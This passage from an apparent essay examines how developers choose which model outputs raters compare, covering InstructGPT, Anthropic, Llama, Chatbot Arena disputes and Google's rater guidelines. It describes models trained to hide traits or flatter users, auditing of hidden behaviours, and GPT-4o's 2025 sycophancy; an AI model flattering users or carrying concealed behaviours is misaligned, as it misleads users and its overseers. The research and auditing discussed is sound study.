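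Some of these differences come from the language model the developer started with. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with ones built on Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". One developer had trained a reward model of each kind on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, and the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

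Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models, built on Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap in values between the two sets of models narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. More data reduced it, but only at about 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

This evidence supports part of the case for testing. Preference data doesn't fully determine a model's values, even when it includes the relevant comparisons, so publishing it can't replace tests. But an auditor who finds that a reward model scores freedom above love can't tell from the scores whether that preference came from the raters or the base model. Newer tools have the same limitation. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a system that learns to explain a reward model from how its scores change when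 answers are altered, then uses the biases it finds to create corrective training data. The system can show what a reward model rewards, but not where those preferences came from. All these methods also require access to the reward model, which companies selling closed models generally don't release.

### What the protocol adds to the data and the model

Tests can show that a chatbot seldom refuses dangerous requests, but not whether raters wanted this. The preference data might show that, but only if the developer hasn't altered it. Someone who received the corrected Arena data without an explanation would think its raters minded refusals less than they did. To avoid this mistake, they would need to know which records the developer had changed and why.

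Discarded pairs cause a similar problem. Suppose two developers release identical datasets in which every answer about bleach is accurate. The first developer's models never wrote a wrong answer, but the second developer's models often did. Raters sometimes preferred the wrong answers, and the second developer discarded those pairs. If both developers train the same base model the same way, the resulting chatbots will behave alike. Knowing the protocols wouldn't help anyone predict that behavior, but it would show that the second chatbot's caution about bleach is partly due to the developer overruling its raters.

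Analysts can partly infer from a dataset how the developer selected its pairs. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* shows that choosing which pairs to keep from an ordinary preference dataset can give a model traits that no single pair reveals, such as replying in a language that never appears in the data. But in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) describe a way to detect such traits. They search for instructions that would make a model fit the data as closely as possible without further training, then have the model put those instructions into words. In one test, a model told to love a certain animal wrote sequences of numbers, and the method named the animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It also worked on preference data that Hu and colleagues had selected to make models flatter users or become misaligned. The method can reveal what the selection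 favors, but it can't recover the discarded pairs or show why the developer dropped them.

If the developer keeps its data private, testers can also use the protocol to decide where to look. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a suspicion about a model is much easier than coming up with the right one. If a developer disclosed that it had filtered out unsafe prompts before rating, for example, testers would know to ask about bleach.

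One result from *AuditBench* suggests that this kind of clue can help a lot. Some of the models praised the work of Anthropic researchers and gave everyone else normal feedback, and an agent that could only chat with them rarely noticed. Another tool had the models write users' messages instead of replies. Many of the imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic, as users in the training data had, and the agent then identified the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. These models learned from documents and example conversations, not from raters' choices, and nobody seems to have tested whether a selection protocol would help auditors as much.

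## What developers publish, from InstructGPT to current system cards

Between 2022 and 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published papers that described much of how they chose the outputs raters compared. Some of the details help explain faults in the models. Newer documents describe far less of the process, so auditors have to guess at it.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, mostly on prompts from customers who tried earlier versions on its website. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI removed near-duplicates and personal information and capped each customer at 200 prompts. The reward model's training set had about 26,600 customer prompts and 6,600 that raters wrote.

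Raters ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. Most outputs came from models that had only learned to imitate written examples, and some from models already trained with RLHF. OpenAI used every pair in a ranking except ties, so one prompt could produce up to 36 comparisons. The paper gives the temperature for later stages of training and for automatic tests, but apparently not for the outputs that raters ranked.

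OpenAI hired about 40 raters through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Nineteen of them answered a survey, and just over half described themselves as Southeast Asian. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but most comparisons had only one rater.

InstructGPT tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that few training prompts contained false premises. They also suspected that the model hedged too much because OpenAI had instructed raters to reward humility about what one knows. Both explanations are guesses, and outsiders could check them only if they knew about the prompts and the instructions.

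OpenAI also published a full set of rater instructions, written for the final evaluation of the model. They put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks, whereas OpenAI had raters put helpfulness first while producing the training data. The paper explains this difference, but someone who read only the instructions could assume they applied to the training data too. According to Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, OpenAI later deleted the instructions, and Lambert recovered a copy.

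### Anthropic's first assistant

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, one of the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues analyzed. Raters chatted with a model and saw two replies at each turn, from the same model or from different ones. The conversation continued from the reply they picked, so each choice influenced what they compared next.

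Anthropic collected two kinds of conversation. In one, raters asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one, so these conversations tended to get worse as they went on. Anthropic's researchers believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised other developers to have raters pick the better reply instead.

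The paper also breaks down the comparisons by the kind of model that wrote the replies:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| An early model, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several replies (usually 16), as scored by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

About 95% of the harmfulness comparisons came from the earliest model, so the data contained almost nothing about how raters would judge harmful replies from the later models, the ones Anthropic was trying to improve. Readers could not have learned this from the rater instructions.

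Anthropic told raters that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise largely let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful. It didn't expect raters to check many facts, and they often preferred replies with links that didn't work. Anthropic dropped comparisons in which the rater expressed only the weakest preference. Most raters came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and they agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time.

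### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta collected far more data for its Llama models, which anyone can download. *Llama 2* (2023) describes more than 1.4 million comparisons. Raters wrote each prompt and chose between two outputs from different variants of the model, sampled at varying temperatures. Meta collected new batches every week because a reward model trained on outputs from an old version of the model can quickly become less accurate when the model is updated.

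For the safety part of the dataset, Meta also recorded whether each output was safe. In 47% of pairs both outputs were safe, in 35% neither was, and in 18% the rater preferred a safe output to an unsafe one. Meta left out every pair in which the rater preferred an unsafe output to a safe one, because it believed people would also find safer answers better.

This means 82% of the safety data can't show whether raters prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, since Meta labeled both outputs the same way. In the remaining 18%, the safe output always wins because Meta left out the pairs in which raters preferred the unsafe one. An analyst who had the data but not the paper would find a unanimous preference for safety. Meta doesn't say how many pairs it left out, but there may have been quite a few, given how often visitors to Arena chose unsafe answers over refusals.

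*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta again showed raters two outputs from different models, some of which specialized in skills such as coding. Raters graded the strength of their preference on four levels, and Meta trained only on comparisons from the two strongest levels. Raters could also edit the winning output, and the edited version ranked above both originals. About 82% of the comparisons were general English, with the rest split between coding, other languages, and reasoning and tool use. Meta did not publish the total number of comparisons. As the model improved, Meta made the prompts more complex to target areas where the model was still weak.

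Some of Llama 3's tone and style came from Meta's choices instead of the raters'. Meta had its latest chat model write 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and kept the one its reward model scored highest as a training example. In later rounds, Meta added instructions to these prompts to steer the answers toward a particular tone, style and format. It also limited the share of examples with phrases such as "I'm sorry", because the data was too apologetic. Someone who knew only that raters had compared outputs could easily attribute Meta's choice of tone to the raters.

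### What newer documents contain

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the public documents on six families of models for answers to ten questions, including how the developer hired raters, chose prompts and filtered the data. Most of the answers came from the 2022 and 2023 papers. Anthropic's 2022 data was the only preference data that any of these developers had released for the models in the survey. In this comparison, the last five rows rely on Chalkidis:

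| Release | Outputs that raters compared | Comparisons discarded | Rater instructions | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 4–9 per prompt, mostly from imitation-trained models | Ties | Full document, for the final evaluation | About 40, with a survey |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | 2 per turn, from three classes of model | Weakest preferences | Excerpts | US-based, with a survey |
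| Llama 2, 2023 | 2 per prompt, from different variants at varied temperatures | Unsafe output preferred to a safe one | Summary | No number or survey |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 2 per prompt, from different models | Two weaker levels of preference | Not published | Not described |
| GPT-5, 2025 | Not described | Not described | Not published | Not described |
| Claude 4, 2025 | Not described | Not described | Not published | Hired through data platforms |
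| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Not described | Not described | Not published | Not described |
| Llama 4, 2025 | Not described | AI classifiers select prompts and responses | Not published | Supplied by vendors |
| Qwen 3, 2025 | Not described | Not described | Not published | Not described |

Earlier versions of some of these models had slightly better documentation. Google reported that raters for the first Gemini compared candidate outputs and also gave feedback on individual ones. Alibaba had raters rank several outputs per prompt for Qwen 2. For Qwen 2.5, it listed six criteria for judging outputs, including truthfulness and conciseness. For Qwen 3, it reported only that this stage of training improves the model's helpfulness, engagement and style. In its documents on GPT-5, OpenAI mentions training the model to flatter users less but doesn't say whether people compared any outputs for that training.

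Several generations of models have come out since Chalkidis finished the survey in August 2025. Anthropic still includes short sections on training data and crowd workers in its system cards, the long safety reports it publishes with new models. In the card for Claude Opus 5, the two sections together take up less than a page (p. 10). The card for Claude Fable 5 opens its section on training data by describing a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic data. Lambert wrote in 2026 that, across the industry, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Outsiders who don't know that balance are unlikely to know which outputs people compared.

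None of Chalkidis's ten questions is about which models wrote the outputs that raters compare or how the developer paired them. The closest is about the form of the feedback, such as comparisons or edits, and Chalkidis concludes that developers are mostly transparent about this. But a developer can report that raters compared two answers without revealing anything that would help a reader spot the missing comparison in the bleach example.

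### The most open releases

Lambert says that no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference comes close to being an exception. Wang and colleagues published the comparisons and explained how they chose the prompts, generated the outputs, instructed the raters and filtered the results, but they didn't release the pairs they threw out. NVIDIA also built its models on Llama 3.3, which Meta had already trained on comparisons it hasn't published, so those models' preferences don't come from the HelpSteer3 data alone.

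Community Alignment has a similar limitation, because Meta released it as a research dataset, not as a record of how the company trained one of its own assistants.

A better counterexample is Open Assistant, a volunteer project from 2023. More than 13,500 people helped write and rate conversations, and the organizers released the data, the guidelines and several models trained on the data. However, volunteers wrote the assistant's replies as well as the prompts, so the project had no protocol for sampling outputs from a model. Lambert's statement therefore holds for models trained the usual way, where raters compare model outputs. The lecture's version, "very few open models", is more cautious and seems easier to defend. The lecture gives the HelpSteer datasets as the best examples.

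The Allen Institute for AI documents its models more fully than any large company does, and it has mostly avoided the question of which outputs to show human raters by not using them. For Tulu 3 (2024), it drew four outputs per prompt from a pool of models, had OpenAI's GPT-4o score them, and paired the highest-scoring output with a lower one. The institute published the prompts, the outputs and the judge's instructions. For the Think versions of Olmo 3, which reason step by step before answering, it used no judge. It paired answers from a larger and a smaller model and always labeled the larger model's answer as preferred. The data for the Instruct versions also included pairs judged by a GPT model.

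Readers can trace these pipelines almost to their origin, but they can't see why GPT-4o scores one answer higher than another, because OpenAI hasn't published the comparisons used to train it. Both models that wrote the pairs for the Think versions belong to the Qwen 3 family, whose row in the table above is blank. An open developer that takes its preferences from a closed model can disclose everything it did and still leave the origin of those preferences unknown.

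### Why developers publish less

Vendor contracts that bar developers from releasing the ratings they buy are part of the explanation. But the developer usually chooses the source models, temperature and pairing rule, since it has to run the models that write the outputs. A contract that keeps the ratings private needn't stop the developer from describing how it produced the outputs. NVIDIA also bought its ratings from vendors and published them, so developers can negotiate terms that allow publication, at least if they ask before signing.

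Competition probably matters more, because a company that has paid to learn which comparisons work has a good reason not to tell its rivals. Lambert estimates that a small contract costs about $500,000 for six weeks of data, and that developers waste millions of dollars on ratings that never reach a final model.

Chalkidis doesn't rule out secrecy but puts more weight on other causes. Developers now focus on reasoning, images and tools, so their reports cover those instead. They may also have nothing new to report about collecting human feedback, and they rely more on AI feedback than before.

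The second of these suggestions, that the published literature already covers the protocol, is hard to reconcile with the competition argument that the protocol is a valuable secret. If developers still choose outputs much as they did in 2022, describing the process would reveal little. If they have found better methods, they have a commercial reason to keep them secret, but then the old papers don't describe how current models were trained.

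Disclosure is also difficult in practice because the process changes during a project. Vendors deliver data in weekly batches, and buyers adjust the task as they go, often throwing out much of the first few batches. OpenAI changed its instructions during the InstructGPT project, and Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds with a changing set of models. A one-page summary that accurately describes the last round could be wrong about the first. One way around this is to count the comparisons separately for different classes of model, as Anthropic's 2022 paper does for three classes.

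### When models do the judging

The growth of AI feedback might seem to make this question less important, because if fewer people compare outputs, it matters less which outputs they see.

This is largely true of tasks that a program can check. When a test shows that code runs correctly, the result doesn't depend on which other answers the model wrote. For that part of training, readers would mainly want to know about the tasks and the tests.

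The selection of outputs also matters when an AI gives feedback on matters of judgment. In the Meta training experiment, GPT-4o did all the judging, yet models learned little about most of the values from independently drawn answers. An AI judge that sees only secular answers can't express a preference between religious and secular ones, just as a person couldn't. The judge also isn't always separate from the model in training. For Qwen 2, Alibaba had a reward model pick the best and worst of the model's own outputs and used them as the pairs for the next step of training.

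Some methods don't need a judge. Lambert explains that to teach a model to follow an instruction, such as starting every sentence with the letter g, a developer can prompt a model once with the instruction and once without it, and label the first output as preferred. The way the developer generates the outputs determines which one is preferred, so readers who had a description of the selection protocol would learn nothing more from the labels.

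AI feedback also makes disclosure easier in some ways. There is no rater privacy to protect, and a developer can publish a judge model's prompt more easily than a long set of instructions it wrote with a vendor. If the judge belongs to another company, terms of service may still limit disclosure. But objections based on vendor contracts become much weaker as models replace human raters, while the need to know about the outputs stays about the same.

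*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that most of the training data was model-generated, but many of the examples were selected using a reward model trained on human raters' comparisons. A small number of human comparisons can therefore influence a much larger amount of synthetic data, so gaps in those comparisons matter more.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing it three days later because the updated model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The episode is a rough test of whether disclosing feedback methods could have helped.

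OpenAI explained what had happened a week after the release, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also said that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

A user who gives a thumbs-up rates one answer without seeing an alternative, and developers can train on such ratings using methods that don't need pairs. A rule that required developers to disclose only how they pair outputs would not have covered the ratings that OpenAI thought had contributed to the problem. To cover cases like this, the rule would have to include other kinds of human feedback.

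Selection still affects these ratings, because only some users press the buttons. The person who rates the answer is also always the person who wrote the prompt. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by OpenAI cofounder John Schulman, about whether different people should write the prompts and rate the answers, since someone who has just expressed an opinion may favor an answer that agrees with it. The older papers report whether raters wrote the prompts. They did for Llama 2 and Anthropic's assistant, while InstructGPT's raters mostly judged prompts from customers. Chalkidis found no such information about GPT-5 or Claude 4.

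If OpenAI had disclosed in advance that it would reward the model for thumbs-ups, someone who knew the research on sycophancy might well have predicted more flattery. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that raters in Anthropic's published data tended to favor answers that matched the user's views. Predicting how much more flattery to expect would also have required knowing the weight OpenAI gave the new signal.

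OpenAI's staff had all of this information and released the update anyway. Some testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't tested specifically for flattery before launch, and trials with a small number of users had gone well. People noticed the problem within days of the release just by using ChatGPT, so public disclosure on release day would have saved very little time. An outside auditor who had learned of the new signal a few weeks earlier might have done more good by asking to see a test for flattery. The case therefore gives some support to confidential disclosure before release, but little to the idea that the public would have foreseen the problem.

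### Published aims and unpublished data

Developers publish long documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These could be more useful to most people than a list of source models and sampling temperatures. Users can tell from them whether a strange answer is a mistake or a policy, and testers can check the model's behavior against them.

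The Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. Someone who relied on the document would have expected the model to flatter users less, but the update's new reward helped make it flatter them more. Lambert describes the path from the Model Spec to the training data to the model's behavior as largely unaudited, because outsiders can't check whether a model reflects the guidance its raters received.

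In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and care, and removed much of the detailed guidance on style. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The change may well improve behavior, but readers can infer less about a particular answer from the document, since two models could both show care while replying quite differently to someone who has lost a parent. The answer then depends more on the examples and comparisons from which the model learned what care looks like.

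Anthropic's constitution is more closely tied to training. In Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges pairs of outputs against written principles, which serve as instructions for an AI rater. An early version of the constitution drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encouraged the model to consider non-Western perspectives. Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026 and explained that Claude uses it to write training conversations and rank possible responses.

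Readers can therefore learn more from the constitution about what Anthropic's AI raters look for than they can from GPT-5's documents about OpenAI's human raters. But the constitution doesn't show which responses Claude ranked or how many Anthropic discarded. Suppose one of its principles is to respect a grieving user's religious beliefs. If Claude also writes the candidate outputs with that principle in mind, some may mention faith, and the ranking can teach the model when to do so. But if the outputs all come from a model that rarely mentions faith, Claude will have almost nothing to choose between when it applies the principle.

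## Chatbot Arena and the dispute over which models voters saw

Outsiders can rarely check how developers or others choose the outputs that people compare. Chatbot Arena, the source of one of the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues analyzed, is a partial exception. The site ranks finished models rather than training them, but someone still has to choose which two answers each voter sees. In 2025, researchers worked out much of how the site made that choice and argued that the method was unfair.

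### How votes become ratings

Chatbot Arena, which began at UC Berkeley in 2023 and is now called Arena, lets visitors compare two models using their own prompts. Visitors can continue the conversation with both models before voting for one, a tie or "both are bad". They learn the models' names only after voting. The platform chooses the two models and changes how often it shows each one as models are added and removed, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). The blogger Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that by April 2025, investors were judging billions of dollars of investment partly on the site's scores.

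Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. On this scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes between them. *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a similar site, reports that since May 2025 Arena's default ranking has corrected for the length and formatting of answers.

The site doesn't have to show every pair equally often. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, proposed choosing pairs according to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about them:

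chance of showing a pair ∝ √(v / n) − √(v / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes on the pair so far and v is the estimated variance of its results. If two pairs have the same variance but one has 100 votes and the other has 1,000, the site would show the first about 31 times as often. In a simulation based on real votes, this rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between models to a given precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. The difference was much smaller for the overall ratings, where the rule needed 16,400 votes and random pairing needed 17,200.

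Unequal sampling needn't bias the ratings, because Arena can give each vote less weight the more often that pair of models appears. If one pair appears four times as often as another, each of its votes counts a quarter as much. But this only works if every pair has some chance of being shown. When two models never meet, there are no votes to reweight, and Arena has to infer the result from how each did against opponents they have in common.

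That inference relies on the Bradley–Terry model being roughly right. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. Correcting for this improved the predicted odds but barely changed the order of the leaderboard. So it matters which models are paired, though perhaps not much for the overall ranking.

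### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million battles with leaderboard snapshots from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters models on the site. They disclose this and explain that they began studying Arena after one of Cohere's open models seemed to appear less often than proprietary ones.

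Arena removes battles involving unreleased models from the data it publishes, so the researchers used a script to find such battles. From January to March 2025, the script visited the site, asked both models in each battle who had trained them, and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so these votes shouldn't have affected the ratings. The script recorded 5,864 battles.

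They included 27 unreleased models whose answers identified them as Meta's, all tested shortly before the company released Llama 4. Google had 10. A smaller search of Arena's leaderboard for image-reading models found 16 more from Meta. A model's answer about who made it can be wrong, and Singh and colleagues invited developers to correct any mistakes.

The researchers also estimated how often each developer's models appeared. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of battles. The highest figure was 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a startup. Each of these figures is the highest of many small daily samples, so it will tend to overstate the true rate. The totals for the whole period are probably more informative. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (ones anyone can download)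 shared 29.7%.

Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing. This had happened to 80% of proprietary models and 88% of open-weight ones, a real but modest difference. Retirement can distort ratings if visitors' prompts change over time. In a simulation with four models, withdrawing one halfway through, just as the prompts shifted toward a different kind of task, produced a completely different final ranking.

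Appearing more often gives a developer more of the prompts that Arena's visitors write, and these are useful because visitors repeat themselves. About 7% of the prompts that Cohere received through Arena in December 2024 came up again word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge:

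| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge didn't improve, so the models seem to have learned what suits Arena's prompts in particular.

### Publishing only the best score

The most serious charge was that developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Suppose a developer submits five identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1200. Different voters judge each copy, so by chance the copies score 1187, 1195, 1201, 1205 and 1212. These scores average 1200, but if the developer publishes only the highest, it gains 12 points without improving the model.

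The expected gain depends on the number of copies and on how noisy the scores are. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points and follows a bell curve, these are the expected gains:

| Identical copies tested | Expected gain from publishing the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Halving the noise, which takes about four times as many votes, halves every number in the table.

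Twelve points would raise a model's expected share of votes against an equally rated model only from 50% to 52%, but it could be worth about four places near the top of the leaderboard, where scores are close together. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that in March 2026 the top model had only a 58% win rate against the model in 20th place. That win rate implies a gap of about 56 points across 19 places, or about three points per place.

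Singh and colleagues tried this on Chatbot Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models scoring between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

The remedy is to collect new votes. If the winning copy in the example gets as many votes after its release as before, and Arena pools them, the expected gain falls from 12 points to 6. If Arena counts only the new votes, the expected gain falls to zero. Hays and colleagues agree that new votes solve the problem with private testing. But they prove that developers can also benefit from entering extra copies publicly, because each copy is another chance at a lucky score. In simulations based on Arena's ratings from January 2026, some models rose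 seven or more places when their developer added a single copy. They propose that developers rank their own models in advance, and that no model be allowed to score higher than one its developer ranked above it.

### Arena's reply

Arena disputed six of the paper's claims. On private testing, it mostly disputed the size of the gain. An early version of the paper's simulation estimated the gain at around 100 points, and Arena objected that this number depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. Arena's own simulation gave about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in. The table above would give the same result with noise of about 5 points, which is plausible for that many votes. The paper now estimates about 50 points for 20 variants, although one of its summaries still has the older figure. Arena seems closer to right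 about the effect of luck alone, but an 11-point gain could still raise a model three or four places before new votes shrink it.

Arena also argued, in a technical note titled *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the paper had confused lucky scores with real differences between versions. If a developer tests 20 versions and releases the one people like most, the benchmark has worked as intended. This is a good point, provided that the public gets the version that was tested, but with Llama 4 it didn't. Meta's entry on the leaderboard was an experimental version customized to appeal to human voters, and in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted in April, Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles and added the downloadable version of the model to the site.

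Arena replied that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was just noise. That is true, but publishing only the best of several scores works by exploiting noise. Arena's reply would be stronger if models with overlapping margins shared a rank, but according to Hays and colleagues, Arena didn't allow ties as of March 2026.

The paper reported that fully open-source models received only about 9% of the data. Arena countered that open models received 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because Arena also counted open-weight models such as Llama. The paper's own figures for fully open-source and open-weight models add up to 38.6%.

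Arena denied favoring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many models as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine in 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. It also denied that the policy was secret, pointing to rules for testing unreleased models that it had published in March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly that developers could test several versions at once, which suggests that the old rules hadn't made this clear. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs, and say that Cohere learned of the practice only after complaining about sampling in late 2024.

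Finally, Arena pointed out that the training experiment used an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, not Arena's voters. This objection is fair, because the experiment shows that Arena data helps on similar prompts but doesn't measure how many places a model would gain on the leaderboard.

Arena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. In the 2024 paper, the purpose of unequal sampling was instead to reduce uncertainty. Reweighting can keep the ratings fair in either case, but developers still receive unequal amounts of data.

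### What changed afterward

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. By late 2026 Arena had clearly adopted one of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested, with no retractions | Arena shares private results only with the developer |
| Cap private versions, for example at three at a time | No fixed cap; developers can test several if there is room |
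| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena also made two changes of its own that address the underlying problems. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2025 it improved how it reweights votes to compensate for some models appearing more often than others. In September it began marking a model's score as "preliminary" if the developer had tested the model anonymously, until enough new votes came in after release. This rule covers more models than Arena's original proposal, which applied the label only when more than ten models were tested in parallel. But the rule requires only "enough" new votes, whereas the proposal specified 2,000.

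In other ways, Arena has become less open. In mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 1, including which models were compared, so that anyone could reproduce the rankings. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026) mentions releasing only "a fraction of the data", but still says that anyone can audit the leaderboard.

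The April policy described the chance of seeing a public model as "typically uniform", with adjustments such as showing new or leading models more often. By late October, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* had dropped that example and mentioned only adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". Neither version gives the rates for individual models. Both guarantee that at least 20% of battles are between public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one.

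Arena does explain some changes in detail. In May 2026 it announced that it had been turning 10% of ordinary one-on-one chats into battles and would start counting the votes. It described how the prompts differed from the usual ones and reported correcting for two biases. Voters in these battles favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the one the visitor had already been chatting with.

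### A public ranking and private training data

Arena had published a sampling rule in 2024, and Singh and colleagues say it committed to a consistent sampling rate that December, partly in response to their questions. But they kept seeing large differences in sampling rates. To show this, they had to compile their own count of which models had appeared. A developer could likewise depart from its published selection protocol, and readers wouldn't know unless someone could compare the protocol with the records.

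Outsiders would find it much harder to do this with a company's training data. Anyone can visit Arena and ask the models who made them, but only a developer's own raters see the answers it asks them to compare. Cohere also had a commercial reason to investigate, because a developer whose models appear less often gets less data. If a developer never shows its raters a religious answer to a grieving user, no competitor loses anything, so perhaps nobody has both the motive and the means to find out.

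A ranking also has a clearer standard of fairness than training data does. Arena is supposed to treat models impartially, and its ratings are meant to estimate how they would perform if every pair were compared equally often. Nobody expects a developer to be impartial between helpful and dangerous answers, and there is no agreed share of answers that should mention faith. The complaint that Arena favored some models therefore doesn't apply directly to training data, where the case for disclosure depends more on what people could learn about the resulting model.

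The two overlap because Arena gives developers conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models. A developer that also trains on the votes could make its model refuse less often, since voters dislike refusals.

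## Rater instructions that became public

Unlike Arena's visitors, who vote for whichever answer they like, paid raters follow written instructions. Developers keep most of these instructions private. One argument for secrecy is that people who know the criteria will exploit them, a risk Google has long faced because it publishes the guidelines for its search raters. When instructions for chatbot raters have become public, it has mostly been by accident.

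### How Google came to publish its search guidelines

Google contracts with more than 10,000 search raters and gives them queries from real searches, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates its search quality rating guidelines*. In a common test, which Google explains in an overview of the guidelines, a rater compares results from the current version of search with results from a proposed version. The task is much like choosing between two chatbot answers.

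Google's search quality rating guidelines leaked before Google published them. A full 125-page copy leaked in 2011, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Publishes The Full Version Of The Search Quality Rating Guidelines* (2015). In 2013 Google released a 43-page version. The internal version had 161 pages, and copies had been circulating among site owners and marketers, as Search Engine Land's *Google Gutted Its Search Quality Rating Guidelines For Public Release* reported at the time. In November 2015 Jennifer Slegg, who writes about search, obtained the latest internal edition. She published a detailed summary but withheld the document for legal reasons, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Latest Search Quality Raters Handbook* (2015). Within days Google released the full text, now 160 pages.

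Google (2015) said it published the 2013 version to be transparent and to help site owners understand what it looks for. The leaks may also have influenced the decision, since marketers with a copy knew more than ordinary site owners, and publishing the full text removed that advantage.

Google has revised the document many times since. It shrank from 175 pages in 2020 to 167 in 2022, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On July 28th* (2022), and had grown to 182 by September 2025. Google lists the changes in each new version. Most are small, but in January 2025 Google brought the descriptions of the lowest ratings into line with its spam policies, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* reports. So a company can publish instructions that keep changing, as long as it dates them and lists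 what changed. Chatbot instructions may change weekly, though, so a developer might have to publish them in batches.

Even Google, which publishes its rating criteria in detail, doesn't disclose which queries it chose for a particular test or which results it put side by side. Outsiders therefore can't tell which criteria raters had a chance to apply.

### Did publication invite gaming?

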